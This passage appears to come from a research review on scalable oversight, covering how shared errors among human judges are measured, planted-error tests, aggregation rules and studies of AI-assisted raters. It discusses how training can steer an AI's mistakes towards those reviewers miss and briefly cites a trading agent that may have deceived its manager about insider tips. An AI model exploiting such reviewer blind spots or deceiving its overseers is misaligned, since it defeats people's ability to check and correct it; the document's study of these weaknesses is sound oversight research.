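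The same subtraction works for wordings and items. Each item has four versions, and the variance of their error rates is 0.003 for item A, 0.167 for item B and 0.007 for item C, an average of 0.059. Because each rate comes from ten judges, chance accounts for 0.146 / 10 = 0.015 of this average, which leaves 0.044 for wording. The error rates of the three items have a variance of 0.108. Differences between versions contribute 0.059 / 4 = 0.015 of this, which leaves 0.093 for items.

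| Part | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 0.093 | 33% |
| Wording | 0.044 | 16% |
| Judge | 0.020 | 7% |
| Residual | 0.126 | 44% |

Three hand-picked items can illustrate the arithmetic but are far too few for a real estimate. The item and wording parts together make up 48% of the total. This share is also the correlation between two judges who answer the same version, which determines the effective number of judges. Because each judge answers each item only once, the residual mixes momentary noise with each judge's own misconceptions about particular items. Asking the same judges some of the same versions again a few weeks later would help to separate the two.

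The item part measures how much the items differ from each other, not the amount of shared error. It would be close to zero if all three items looked like C, even though the judges would then be wrong nine times out of ten. The procedure therefore ends by counting the items that most judges get wrong under most wordings, which here is one in three. The stricter definition of a systematic error requires failure under every wording. C meets that too, but in real data a lucky result under one wording could exclude an item that should be counted. Reporting how many items behave like B is also useful, since a system that chooses its own wording can exploit them.

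### How many judges, wordings and items

Using ten judges per version reduces the risk of mistaking random error for shared error. If each judge has a 40% chance of error on an item under every wording, the errors are random, and the majority of a large panel would almost certainly be right. But with three judges per version, there is a 13% chance that most of them will be wrong on at least three of the four versions, so that the item is wrongly counted as a shared error. With ten judges per version, the chance falls to 1.6%.

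Testing too few wordings is a common mistake. A tester who used only wording 2 of item B would report a shared error, and one who used only wording 1 would report no problem. Two wordings are not much safer, because a tester who picked two of the four at random would have a one in six chance of picking both bad ones and the same chance of picking both good ones.

The number of items matters most for finding rare shared errors, and extra judges cannot make up for having too few. If a share s of items has a shared error, the chance that a random sample of n items contains none is (1 − s)ⁿ. The table assumes that the test detects every shared error in the sample.

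| Share of items with a shared error | Chance that 100 items include none | Items needed for a 95% chance of including one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 37% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 99% | 29,956 |

With four wordings of each item and ten judges per wording, 299 items require about 12,000 answers and 2,995 items require about 120,000. A tester can avoid most of this work by screening many items with a few judges, then running the full design with new judges on the items where the first judges seem to err. Even a large test may miss errors that matter in training, because selecting among many candidates makes rare errors common.

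Similar items also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated items. One of the datasets described below contains 452 arguments about only 113 questions, and judges who misunderstand a question will probably misjudge several of the arguments about it.

An average error rate can hide shared errors even when the sample contains many of them. An average of 9.25% could mean that judges err equally often on every item, or that they err 5% of the time on 95% of the items and 90% of the time on the rest. Testers should therefore publish the error rate for every item, or at least the distribution of those rates.

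### Planting errors

Most raters read a long answer and decide whether it is sound. Marking a judge's answers to questions does not test this directly, but a tester can do so by planting errors in otherwise plausible work. The tester needs to measure both the share of planted errors that judges catch and the share of sound answers that they wrongly reject, because a judge who rejected everything would catch every error.

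*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides material for such tests in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and Lojban. An extended version (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team made it. For graduate-level science questions, a language model drafted flawed solutions. Specialists, most with PhDs, then reworked most of the drafts so that the errors might fool a non-expert with time to search the internet. For programming problems, GPT-4 inserted subtle bugs into working code. The team ran the altered programs to confirm that they failed, then kept 325 whose bugs GPT-4 itself did not notice when asked to check them.

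The medical set uses a model's real mistakes on exam questions, which the team picked mostly because the model got them wrong. On the 222 questions that passed quality control, a single clinician rejected 44% of the flawed answers and 8% of the correct ones. The clinicians could look things up and reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question.

The datasets also record what is wrong with each flawed answer, because a judge can reject a flawed answer for the wrong reason. The clinicians' explanations matched the reference description of the error for only 34% of flawed answers, ten percentage points below the share they rejected. This figure is rough because a language model judged the matches. A judge who rejects answers for the wrong reasons may do no better than chance when the style of the answers changes.

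Catch rates can also depend on how many errors judges expect. For the last 170 medical questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on such questions. The clinician who reviewed every question then agreed with the model 58% of the time, down from 69%. The other clinicians' agreement hardly changed. A test that warns judges about errors, or contains far more of them than ordinary work, may therefore make judges look more vigilant than they usually are.

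In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) planted errors in an AI system's verdicts instead of in the work it judged, by changing some of its scores by at least two points. Twelve people with teaching experience first scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, with a warning that it could be wrong, and rated how far they agreed. The participants disagreed with 44% of the 26 valid planted errors and with 10% of the AI scores that were roughly right. They caught 29% of two-point errors, 41% of three-point errors and 55% of four-point errors. They caught 51% of the errors that made a score too high and 40% of those that made it too low.

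The practical effect of these rates depends on how common errors are. If 50 of an AI system's 1,000 scores were wrong, judges with these rates would catch 22 and miss 28. They would also reject 95 correct scores, so fewer than one in five of their rejections would be justified.

An average catch rate also doesn't show whether the judges missed the same errors. Each of the 12 experts may have had a 44% chance of catching any given planted error, or all 12 may have caught the same 44% and missed the rest. Testers should report how many judges caught each planted error, to distinguish between these cases.

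Planted errors may also be unlike the errors judges will face. Dong and colleagues kept only errors that someone could verify from the video alone, which excludes those that require knowledge of the subject to verify. Recchia and colleagues warn that the errors in their datasets may differ from those of deceptive models or models trained to debate.

### Testing answers selected for approval

Training makes this difference worse because it selects for errors that judges miss. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that optimisation pressure concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those human reviewers are least likely to catch.

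A measured catch rate can quickly go out of date. Suppose there are 100 errors, half obvious and half subtle, and a reviewer has an 80% chance of catching each obvious error and a 10% chance of catching each subtle one. The expected catch rate is 45%. If training then eliminates the errors the reviewer catches, an average of 10 obvious and 45 subtle errors remain, and a new reviewer with the same abilities will catch only 23% of them. After another round of training, an equally able reviewer will catch 13% of the remaining errors.

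Testers therefore have to repeat the test on selected answers, such as the winners among many candidates or the output of the trained system. Experts establish which of these answers are right, new judges assess them, and the testers compare the judges' error rate with the rate for unselected answers to the same questions. A much higher error rate on the selected answers suggests that selection favours answers that judges tend to get wrong. Experts have to check new answers after each round of training, because nobody knows in advance which of the selected answers are wrong.

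### Checks without known answers

Contradictions between answers can reveal some errors even when nobody knows the right answers. Answers can contradict each other across two versions of one question, as in the disease problem, or across logically connected questions. For example, a four-choice question with one right answer can be split into four true-or-false questions, and judges who do not mark exactly one option as true have made a mistake.

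Contradictions put a lower limit on the error rate. Let d be the share of two-choice items on which the majority verdicts on two versions contradict each other. Exactly one verdict in each contradictory pair is wrong, so the error rate over both versions is

Error rate = d/2 + share of items on which both verdicts are wrong

If the two verdicts contradict each other on 12% of items, at least 6% of the verdicts are wrong. But a consistency check cannot detect shared errors, where both verdicts are wrong. In the invented data, the check would flag item B but could not distinguish item A, where the majority is always right, from item C, where the majority is always wrong.

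Agreement between judges is no better a guide. Two judges picked at random from the 40 would agree 62% of the time on item A and 82% of the time on item C, so someone who took agreement for accuracy would trust the wrong item more. Dong and colleagues found that their experts agreed more after seeing the AI's comments, and they present this as independent evidence that the AI helps experts reach more consistent judgements. But agreement would also rise if the comments had drawn everyone towards the same mistake.

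The remaining option is to compare quick judgements with slower, more expensive ones from people with more expertise, time or evidence. This can reveal errors caused by haste or ignorance, but the people providing the reference judgements may share the judges' errors. One video in the EduPanel study placed the copying of DNA in the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 experts accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they first scored the video, though one remarked that they did not know enough to judge. The AI caught the mistake. If the experts' consensus had been the reference, the AI's correct objection would have counted as an error.

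The choice of reference can change the results substantially. In the EduPanel study, the AI's scores differed by an average of 0.85 points from the experts' unaided consensus, but by only 0.55 from a reference that one researcher had settled after reading the AI's comments. The consensus may contain errors that the experts share, and the researcher may have picked up errors from the AI, so neither figure is a reliable measure of the AI's accuracy.

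Quality control on the reference answers can also remove the shared errors that a tester is looking for. On 97 of the 319 medical questions in *FindTheFlaws*, neither of the two clinicians chose the answer in the key. Recchia and colleagues could not tell whether the clinicians were wrong, the key was wrong or British and American practice differed, so they left these questions out of their results. This is reasonable for a dataset that needs dependable labels, but if both clinicians made the same mistake on a question with a correct key, that question is discarded too, and the remaining questions will understate how often experts err together. Testers should report how many disputed questions they removed and, where they can, settle them by a method that does not rely on human judgement, such as running the code in a programming question.

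## Combining judgements when the majority may be wrong

A majority vote uses only each judge's verdict on the question, and it fails whenever most judges make the same mistake. Other rules also use judges' track records, their confidence, their guesses about what other judges will say, or the arguments they give each other. Each can overturn a wrong majority in the right conditions. Whether they correct a shared error depends mostly on how they treat the few judges who disagree.

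### Estimating each judge's reliability

The least demanding rule needs only the judges' verdicts, as long as several judges answer many of the same questions. The statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published it in 1979. In a simple two-choice version, judge j has a fixed chance aⱼ of being right, and errors are independent, so one judge's mistake on a question doesn't change the chance that another judge will make it too. An overseer who knew every aⱼ would do best to weight each vote by ln[aⱼ / (1 − aⱼ)] and choose the answer with the larger total. A judge who is right 95% of the time gets a weight of 2.9, and one who is right 55% of the time gets 0.2, so two of the more accurate judges outvote twenty of the less accurate ones. The full model gives each judge a separate error rate for each kind of mistake, such as passing flawed work or rejecting sound work.

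Nobody knows these rates in advance, so the procedure estimates them from the verdicts:

1. Take the majority answer to each question as provisionally right.
2. Score every judge against the provisional answers.
3. Work out the answers again, weighting each judge by their score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

(The published method carries probabilities from step to step instead of definite answers, but the logic is the same.)

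This works well against careless raters, whose mistakes are unrelated, but it fails when judges share an error. Suppose five judges answer 100 questions, and four of them get the same 20 wrong because of a misconception the fifth doesn't share. The majority is wrong on those 20 and right on nearly all of the other 80, so step 2 scores the judges against an answer key that contains the misconception.

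| | Right on the 80 | Right on the 20 | Actual accuracy | Estimated accuracy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the four | 90% | 0% | 72% | 92% | 2.4 |
| The fifth judge | 95% | 95% | 95% | 77% | 1.2 |

The model ranks the best judge as the worst. When the fifth judge disagrees with the other four about one of the 20 questions, the model gives odds of about 5,200 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. The odds are this high because the model assumes that the judges make errors independently. Four independent judges with an accuracy of 92% would all get the same question wrong about once in 24,000 questions, so the model treats their agreement as nearly conclusive.

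*Best-of-∞* (2025), a paper on combining answers from language models, says the method assumes that the most frequent answer is correct. That description is accurate when most judges share an error, but it is slightly too strong in general, because a reliable minority can overrule a careless majority.

Scoring judges against known answers fixes only half of the problem. With the true accuracies of 72% and 95%, each of the four judges gets a weight of 0.94 and the fifth gets 2.94. The four have a combined weight of 3.78, so the wrong answer still wins at odds of 2.3 to 1. To get these questions right, the overseer would also have to know that the four make the same mistakes, and count them as closer to one judge than four.

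### Weighting by confidence

Asking judges how sure they are is easy, and the answers can help. *The role of metacognition in human social interactions* describes how Bahrami, Olsen, Latham and colleagues (2010) tested pairs of people on a difficult visual task. Each person saw two brief displays of six striped patches and decided which display contained a patch with slightly different contrast. When the two disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer. Pairs of similar ability did better than their better member, even though nobody told them which answers were right, but pairs of very unequal ability did worse than their better member. Both results fit a model in which people accurately tell each other how confident they are on each trial.

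In *When Are Two Heads Better than One and Why?*, Koriat (2012) obtained the gain without any conversation. He tested 38 students alone on the same task, then paired them afterwards and took the answer of whichever member was more confident, after adjusting for differences in people's general confidence. He then did the same for comparisons of lines and shapes, which included many items that most people get wrong.

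| Items | Better member right | More confident answer right | Less confident answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd patch | 67.8% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Lines, most people right | 81.6% | 85.0% | 77.1% |
| Lines, most people wrong | 25.0% | 17.1% | 34.2% |
| Shapes, most people right | 83.3% | 86.7% | 81.3% |
| Shapes, most people wrong | 28.1% | 22.5% | 29.7% |

On items that most people got wrong, choosing the more confident answer was less accurate than relying on either member of the pair alone. Koriat concludes that confidence is related to how common an answer is, not to whether it is correct. He suggests that people feel sure when most of the considerations they think of support the same answer. Since people draw on similar considerations, the most common answer is also the one they feel surest about. For example, the more confident person is probably right when two people disagree about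 whether Oslo or Copenhagen is the capital of Norway, but probably wrong when they disagree about whether Canberra or Sydney is the capital of Australia.

Weighting votes by confidence is less extreme than trusting one person, but it overturns a large majority only when the difference in confidence is large. If 65% of judges are wrong, each correct vote must weigh on average 65/35 = 1.86 times as much as each wrong one. If a vote's weight is the judge's confidence above 50%, the level of a coin toss, and the wrong judges are 70% sure, the right ones must be at least 87% sure. If the weight is the stated confidence itself, from 50% to 100%, the wrong judges win whenever their average confidence is above 54%, even if all the right judges are certain.

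If an overseer could recognise the questions that mislead most people, it could trust the less confident judge on those. When Koriat's paper came out, *The Psychologist* reported that the psychologist Ralph Hertwig had asked whether any cue could identify such questions in advance. Without one, weighting judgements by confidence improves accuracy on average but lowers it when most people are misled. Training is likely to make those cases more common, because a system whose reward depends on judges' confidence gains by making them feel sure. Judges can become more confident in wrong answers even when they try to check them, as happened with the freelancers who researched GPT-4's claims.

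### The surprisingly popular answer

In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) ask each judge to say which answer is right and to estimate what percentage of the other judges will choose each answer. Their method selects the answer whose share of the votes is higher than the judges' average prediction.

Suppose judges are asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and 65% say yes. The capital is Harrisburg, but Philadelphia is more famous. Those who say yes expect 78% of judges to say yes. Those who say no expect 70%, because they realise that most people don't know Harrisburg is the capital. The average prediction is 0.65 × 78% + 0.35 × 70%, or about 75%. This leaves a predicted 25% for "no", but "no" gets 35% of the votes, so it is surprisingly popular and wins. The real figures were similar. McCoy said in an interview carried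 by RetailWire that about a third of a group of MIT students got the question right, and that the students had predicted 23% would.

The argument for the rule compares two possible worlds. In the actual one, Philadelphia is not the capital, but 65% of people say it is. If it were the capital, more people would say so, perhaps 90%. Judges know roughly how people would answer in each world but not which world they are in, so their predictions fall somewhere between 65% and 90%. The actual vote for the wrong answer, 65%, is at the bottom of that range, so it is below the average prediction.

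Votes and confidence alone cannot always identify the right answer, even with perfectly rational judges. Prelec and colleagues construct two questions on which two thirds of judges say yes and are 2/3 sure, while one third say no and are 5/6 sure. The right answer is no to the first question and yes to the second, so any rule that uses only votes and confidence must get one of them wrong. Asking judges to predict how others will vote makes it possible to tell the questions apart. In their model, judges predict on average that 81% will vote yes on the first question and 42% on the second. The actual figure is 67% on both, which is lower than predicted on the first question and higher than predicted on the second.

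In tests on 490 questions, the surprisingly popular rule made 21% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions that also asked about confidence, it made 36% fewer errors than a majority vote and 24% fewer than a confidence-weighted one. The gain was largest for questions about state capitals, at 48%. The tests with art dealers show how a majority of experts can make the same mistake. The average dealer had a 30% chance of correctly judging that a work worth $100,000 would sell for more than $30,000, but a majority of the dealers got this right only 10% of the time. Each dealer had sensibly allowed for the fact that few works are expensive, and the vote counted that fact once for each person. The surprisingly popular rule in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high valuation from 50% to about 25%.

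The rule works only if a minority of respondents is informed. In the Philadelphia example, the people who know about Harrisburg cast the votes that make "no" more popular than predicted. If nobody knows the answer, the few dissenting votes are slips or guesses and carry no information about the truth. If 95% of judges then choose the wrong answer after predicting that 90% would, the rule selects that wrong answer. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the rule can only find the answer that best fits the evidence the respondents have.

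The rule has difficulty correcting a large wrong majority, even when some judges know better. In the Linda problem, 85% of undergraduates gave the impossible answer, so the rule would choose the right answer only if the undergraduates predicted, on average, that more than 85% would give the impossible one. People who find the prediction hard tend to say 50%, which pulls the average down. In the Philadelphia example, the wrong answer would win if more than 40% of the judges predicted 50%. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk seem to have done something similar on a set of general knowledge questions. The average prediction was between 40% and 60% for 81% of those questions, compared with 22% in the other studies, and the rule cut errors by only 14%.

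Later tests asked for forecasts, where nobody can already know the answer. In a 2020 study, Rutchick and colleagues tried the rule on football and basketball games and the 2018 US midterm elections. It did slightly better than other methods when the respondents had proven expertise.

For AI feedback, the rule would be most useful where a few raters can see a flaw that the others miss. A rater who spots a subtle bug will reject the program and expect most others to approve it, which is the pattern the rule relies on. But if training selects for flaws that nobody notices, there would be no informed minority left.

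### Discussion before voting

Discussion lets a judge who knows something tell the others. Navajas, Niella and colleagues (2017), in *Aggregated knowledge from a small number of debates*, tested the effect of discussion on 5,180 people at a live event. The audience had 20 seconds to answer each of eight numerical questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five and discussed four of the questions, with one minute per question to agree on an answer. Finally, everyone answered all eight questions again on their own.

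The average of all 5,180 initial answers had 52% less error than an individual answer. The average of just four groups' answers had 49% less error than the average of the 1,400 initial answers from people in groups with complete data. Averaging 1,400 separate answers removes almost all random error, so most of the remaining error was bias that the crowd shared. Discussion must have reduced that bias, which adding more people could not have done. On questions that people had not discussed, averaging their revised answers instead of their first ones reduced the error by less than 3%, so having a second try does not explain the gain. The groups also did better than seven simple rules for combining their members' initial answers, including the median and a confidence-weighted average. In a follow-up with 100 people, participants said that sharing arguments had contributed most to their agreement.

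The gain depended on keeping the groups separate. Answers moved closer together within each group but further apart between groups. Averaging revised answers therefore gave 26% less error when each answer came from a different group than when the answers came from a few whole groups.

Rough reasoning helps with most of these questions, and people can do it together. Someone who remembers that a storey is about three metres high can improve the whole group's estimate of the tower. It is less clear that discussion helps when every member shares a misconception. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* distinguishes problems with a demonstrable answer from matters of judgement. When an answer can be demonstrated, a person who knows it can sometimes win others over by argument without sounding confident. Arguments about matters of judgement are hard to formulate, and confidence should count for more.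 If confidence decides the group's answer, discussion is subject to Koriat's problem. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* summarises later work by Koriat in which pairs kept relying on confidence when it misled them, and so did worse than individuals.

Discussion can also make an error harder to correct. In research that the Association for Psychological Science describes in *Two Heads Are Not Always Better Than One*, people who had made a judgement with a partner were more confident in it and took less advice from others. A group that discusses a case before an expert reviews it may therefore take the expert's comments less seriously.

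*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found no benefit from group discussion in an experiment closer to AI oversight. People read a debate between two AI systems about a little-known technology and chose which of two statements was true. Groups of two to four then discussed the question for three to ten minutes with a neutral coordinator. They were right 63.0% of the time before the discussion and 62.2% after it. One likely reason is that everyone had read the same arguments, so members had little to tell each other.

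Requiring judges to agree may make a panel less accurate. When Carro and colleagues put three copies of one AI model on a panel that had to reach consensus, the judge in the minority switched sides in 54% of cases, while judges in the majority switched in 5%. Panels that began with a correct majority fell from 93% accuracy to 82%. People may conform less readily than copies of a model do, but an overseer can easily guard against conformity by recording each judge's verdict before the discussion. This also preserves evidence of dissent that discussion might erase.

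### Judges with different backgrounds

All of these rules work better when judges make different mistakes, so it makes sense to recruit people with different training or experience, on the assumption that they hold different misconceptions. Some errors, such as the one in the Linda problem, are common to nearly everyone, and changing who is recruited will not remove them.

Even when backgrounds do matter, mixing judges may not change the majority. Suppose that 20% of programmers and 70% of lawyers are right on some question. In a panel with equal numbers of each, only 45% are right, so the majority is still wrong. Lawyers would have to make up more than 60% of the panel to reverse the vote, and the overseer does not know that lawyers are more likely to be right on this question. But if the overseer tallies the two professions separately, the disagreement between them shows that the question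 needs a closer look. A combined count of 55 to 45 would not show that the professions disagree.

Most of the recent measurements concern AI judges. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) estimated the correlation between errors in juries made up of copies of one model, and found it to be 0.94 to 0.97 for one model on a benchmark called LLMBar and 0.66 to 0.71 for another. At a correlation of 0.95, any number of copies is worth at most 1/0.95, or 1.05, independent judges. Predictions of a jury's accuracy that assumed independence were typically off by about eight percentage points on that benchmark, and allowing for the correlation reduced the error to less than one point.

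Using different models as judges helps less than it would if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 83 cases in which one judging model was confidently wrong. In 82 of them, the median verdict of three language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek was the same wrong answer. No jury reliably outperformed the best single judge. Some of the reference labels in these cases may be wrong, but an overseer could not tell which from the jury's verdicts.

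Carro and colleagues found more benefit when AI judges discussed their verdicts. In mixed panels of seven judges, drawn from five models and assigned different personas, discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64%. In uniform panels of seven copies of one model, accuracy fell slightly, from 51% to 48%. The reason seems to be that judges in a correct minority abandoned their answer more often than judges in an incorrect minority in the uniform panels (17% of the time versus 9%), but less often in the mixed panels (11% versus 28%). The experiment changed models and personas together, so it cannot show which of them mattered, and it did not test voting with mixed panels.

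The safest way to choose human judges is to measure how strongly their errors correlate. An overseer can give candidate groups the same questions with known answers, then combine groups whose errors are weakly correlated. An overseer who instead chooses groups that differ in nationality or profession is only guessing that their errors are weakly correlated.

### Tests on feedback for AI systems

Researchers have barely tested these methods on feedback used to train AI systems. UK AISI lists confidence weighting, pooling several raters and discussion before rating as open questions for alignment. The closest experiments, from 2025 and 2026, measure the quality of combined judgements but do not train a system on them.

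In the human part of their study, Carro and colleagues reanalysed their data to see how groups would have voted after reading the AI debates. Individuals in the same experiments were right 61.3% of the time, a plain majority vote 62.5%, and a confidence-weighted vote 65.3%. If there were 72 group decisions, which would fit these percentages, confidence weighting got two more right than the plain majority. Most of the improvement over people's initial beliefs came from reading the debates.

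Confidence was more useful for deciding which verdicts to keep. Judgements with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, though only 28% of judgements were that confident. Someone collecting training data might accept discarding the rest. But on Koriat's account, the wrong verdicts that remain will tend to be answers that most people find convincing, and those are the ones a system can learn to exploit. Carro and colleagues do not report confidence separately for the questions that most judges got wrong. They also wrote the true and false statements themselves, without having experts check them.

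In *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation*, Kagrecha, Marklund and colleagues (2025) tested a learned rule for combining ratings. They asked 39 workers in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, and trained a model to predict how one half of the workers would answer from the answers of a few people in the other half. With ratings on a five-point scale, the model predicted as well as a form of averaging while using 44% fewer people. With yes-or-no answers, it had almost no advantage. The method is a good way to save money on questions of taste or values, where the developer wants to know the population's opinion. On questions of fact, it would reproduce a shared error from fewer raters, because it is trained to predict what more raters would say.

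The table lists what each method needs and how it fails when most judges make the same mistake.

| Method | Assumption | Failure when the error is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Estimating reliability (Dawid–Skene) | Judges' errors are independent | The shared error becomes the inferred truth, and judges who avoid it lose weight |
| Weighting by confidence | Judges who are right are more confident, by enough to outweigh the rest | The common wrong answer gains weight |
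| Surprisingly popular answer | Some judges know the answer, and judges can predict how others will vote | The wrong answer wins if nobody knows better or if many predictions default to 50% |
| Discussion in separate small groups | Someone has a good argument that the others can recognise | Confident or more numerous members win over those who were right |
| Judges with different backgrounds | Different groups hold different misconceptions | Nothing changes if all groups hold the misconception, and a mixed majority can still be wrong if only some do |

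## Giving judges help from AI systems

An AI system might find the right answer even when every judge on a panel makes the same mistake, because it learned from different material and may fail on different questions. The hope is that judges and the system will catch each other's mistakes, which researchers call human–AI complementarity. But judges may over-rely on the system, accepting wrong advice on questions they would have answered correctly alone. They then repeat the system's mistakes, so their approval gives an overseer little information beyond the system's own answer.

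According to Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 106 experiments and found that people working with an AI system did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the system, but scalable oversight is meant for cases where the system is better.

### How much people and AI systems could correct each other

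*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, published in October 2026, measures this on 3,957 items with known answers, using 35,613 judgements from 416 raters. The items come from eight datasets. Some are about whether an AI system's message was deceptive or whether a household robot should carry out a task, and others are factual questions. The human verdict on each item was the most common answer of three raters. Without help, this verdict was right on 62.5% of items, and the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right on 65.3%.

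| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% | 62.5% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% | 37.5% |
| Total | 65.3% | 34.7% | 100% |

An ideal chooser, which picks the right verdict whenever either side gives it, would score 65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%. With Gemini 3 Flash in place of Sonnet, the ideal chooser would score 76.6%.

People and Sonnet still share many errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.375 × 0.347 = 13% of items, but both were wrong on 22%. On the held-out test items, the correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Gemini. The formula for the effective number of judges gives about 1.42 independent judges for a human panel and a model together, and about 1.25 for the two models.

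This makes people useful even when they are less accurate than a second model. People corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets. For example, on one group of robot tasks, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet was more useful on the safe tasks, where it accepted 15 that people needlessly refused.

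The 78.0% is an upper limit, and probably a generous one, because the ideal chooser benefits from lucky guesses. Someone who flipped a coin on yes-or-no questions would be right on half of Sonnet's errors. If every item were a yes-or-no question, an ideal chooser between Sonnet and the coin would score 82.7%, though nobody could tell which flips to trust. The study also used only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%, so the figures don't show how much people could add in ordinary work.

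### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

Two conditional accuracies show whether help preserves the corrections. Let a be the model's accuracy, q₁ the human accuracy on items the model gets right, and q₀ the human accuracy on items it gets wrong. Then

Human accuracy = a·q₁ + (1 − a)·q₀

Ideal chooser's accuracy = a + (1 − a)·q₀

Help that makes people follow the model raises q₁ and lowers q₀. When the model is usually right, the gain in q₁ counts for more than the loss in q₀, so human accuracy can rise. But q₁ covers only items the model already gets right, so it doesn't appear in the second formula, and people can improve on the model only through q₀.

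The October 2026 study tested two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet proposed up to three candidate answers in random order, with a short reason for each but without its confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater. The last three rows of the table, and the accuracies where the model was right, are calculated from the paper's other figures.

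| | Sonnet: no help | Sonnet: candidate answers | Gemini: no help | Gemini: subtasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human accuracy on all items | 62.5% | 61.7% | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Human accuracy where the model was right (q₁) | 76% | 84% | 78% | 89% |
| Human accuracy where the model was wrong (q₀) | 36.7% | 20.6% | 36.2% | 21.8% |
| Items where people could correct the model | 12.7% | 7.1% | 13.2% | 8.0% |
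| Ideal chooser | 78.0% | 72.4% | 76.6% | 71.4% |
| Correlation between human and model errors | 0.39 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 0.68 |

People gained two points with the subtasks, but they corrected far fewer of Gemini's errors, and the ideal chooser lost five points. People's errors also became about as similar to Gemini's as the two models' errors are to each other. The gain in the first row is therefore not enough to show that the subtasks helped. Training Gemini on these verdicts would reward more of its existing mistakes.

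When Sonnet preferred a wrong answer, listing a correct alternative rarely led raters to choose it. On the dataset about deceptive messages, only 11% of the raters who chose a listed answer in such cases chose the right one. In one item, a trading agent bought shares after insider tips and told its manager that it had considered the tips. The reference answer was that this message was not deceptive, and all three unassisted raters agreed. All three raters who saw Sonnet's candidates said it was deceptive, and they were less confident on average than the unassisted raters.

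Gemini's subtasks failed in a different way. The method was supposed to give people the uncertain parts of a task, but on a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini completed 96% of the subtasks itself, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Splitting a question into parts may do little to remove a shared error if the system being checked has already answered those parts.

The averages also combine very different results from different datasets. Both forms of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness. Candidate answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions, where Sonnet could not search the web while assisting. On detailed but unsafe robot plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with subtasks.

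These comparisons do not establish that the help caused the changes. The researchers ran the conditions as separate studies on a recruitment website, and their records do not show that they assigned people at random. Eleven people rated all the robot tasks without help, while 43 rated them with subtasks, so a few unusual raters could have strongly affected the results. Each form of help also came from only one model, so we cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the model. In addition, the software at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers about cultural knowledge because of their format, but almost none of the answers given with subtasks. This difference produced most of the apparent benefit of subtasks on that dataset until the researchers fixed the problem.

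Still, differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the whole pattern. Less careful raters would probably do worse on every kind of item, but the assisted raters did better where the model was right and worse where it was wrong, as one would expect if they were following it.

### Deferring instead of checking

Some earlier results looked much better. When Bowman and colleagues let people chat with a model in 2022, they did better than they had alone and better than the model. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found signs that people had done this on the exam questions without examining the model's reasoning much. People sent an average of 4.5 messages in conversations that led to a right answer and 5.6 in those that led to a wrong one, and accuracy was highest when they sent none.

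One explanation is that people answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. Suppose someone knows the answers to 40% of four-choice questions and guesses on the others, which gives 55% accuracy. A model is right 65% of the time, both overall and on the questions the person doesn't know. If the person defers to it on those questions, the pair scores 40% + 0.6 × 65% = 79%. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, the pair scores 97%, only two points more than the model alone. Deferring also doesn't protect the person from the model's wrong answers on questions they can't answer themselves, which are the questions scalable oversight is meant for.

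The message counts are only indirect evidence for this, since people probably also send more messages about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues found no such pattern in the questions about long stories. People could not have known those answers beforehand, so something else must have produced the gain on those questions.

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, with questions on law, surgery or medicine, and Lojban, chosen so that laypeople could rarely answer them from memory. In the first, 192 people each answered four two-choice questions, chatted with GPT-3.5 and then revised their answers. The model's direct answer was right on three of each person's four questions, so anyone who always copied it would have scored 75%. People who only chatted with the model scored 69%, significantly less than that. Those who first read the model's arguments for both answers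 scored 73%, which was not significantly different from either the model or the other group.

The version presented at the AAAI conference in 2026 describes this experiment as preliminary and omits its most encouraging result. In the 2025 preprint, Recchia and colleagues report that people who had read both arguments were more accurate on questions where the model's direct answer was wrong, with no matching loss where it was right. Complementarity requires this kind of improvement. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and it rests on one question per person, so the result needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

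In 72 conversations reported in the preprint, people reached the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of these, the model gave arguments for the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people got the model to contradict itself, combined information from different replies, or did both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably fail against a model that deceives competently or is consistently mistaken.

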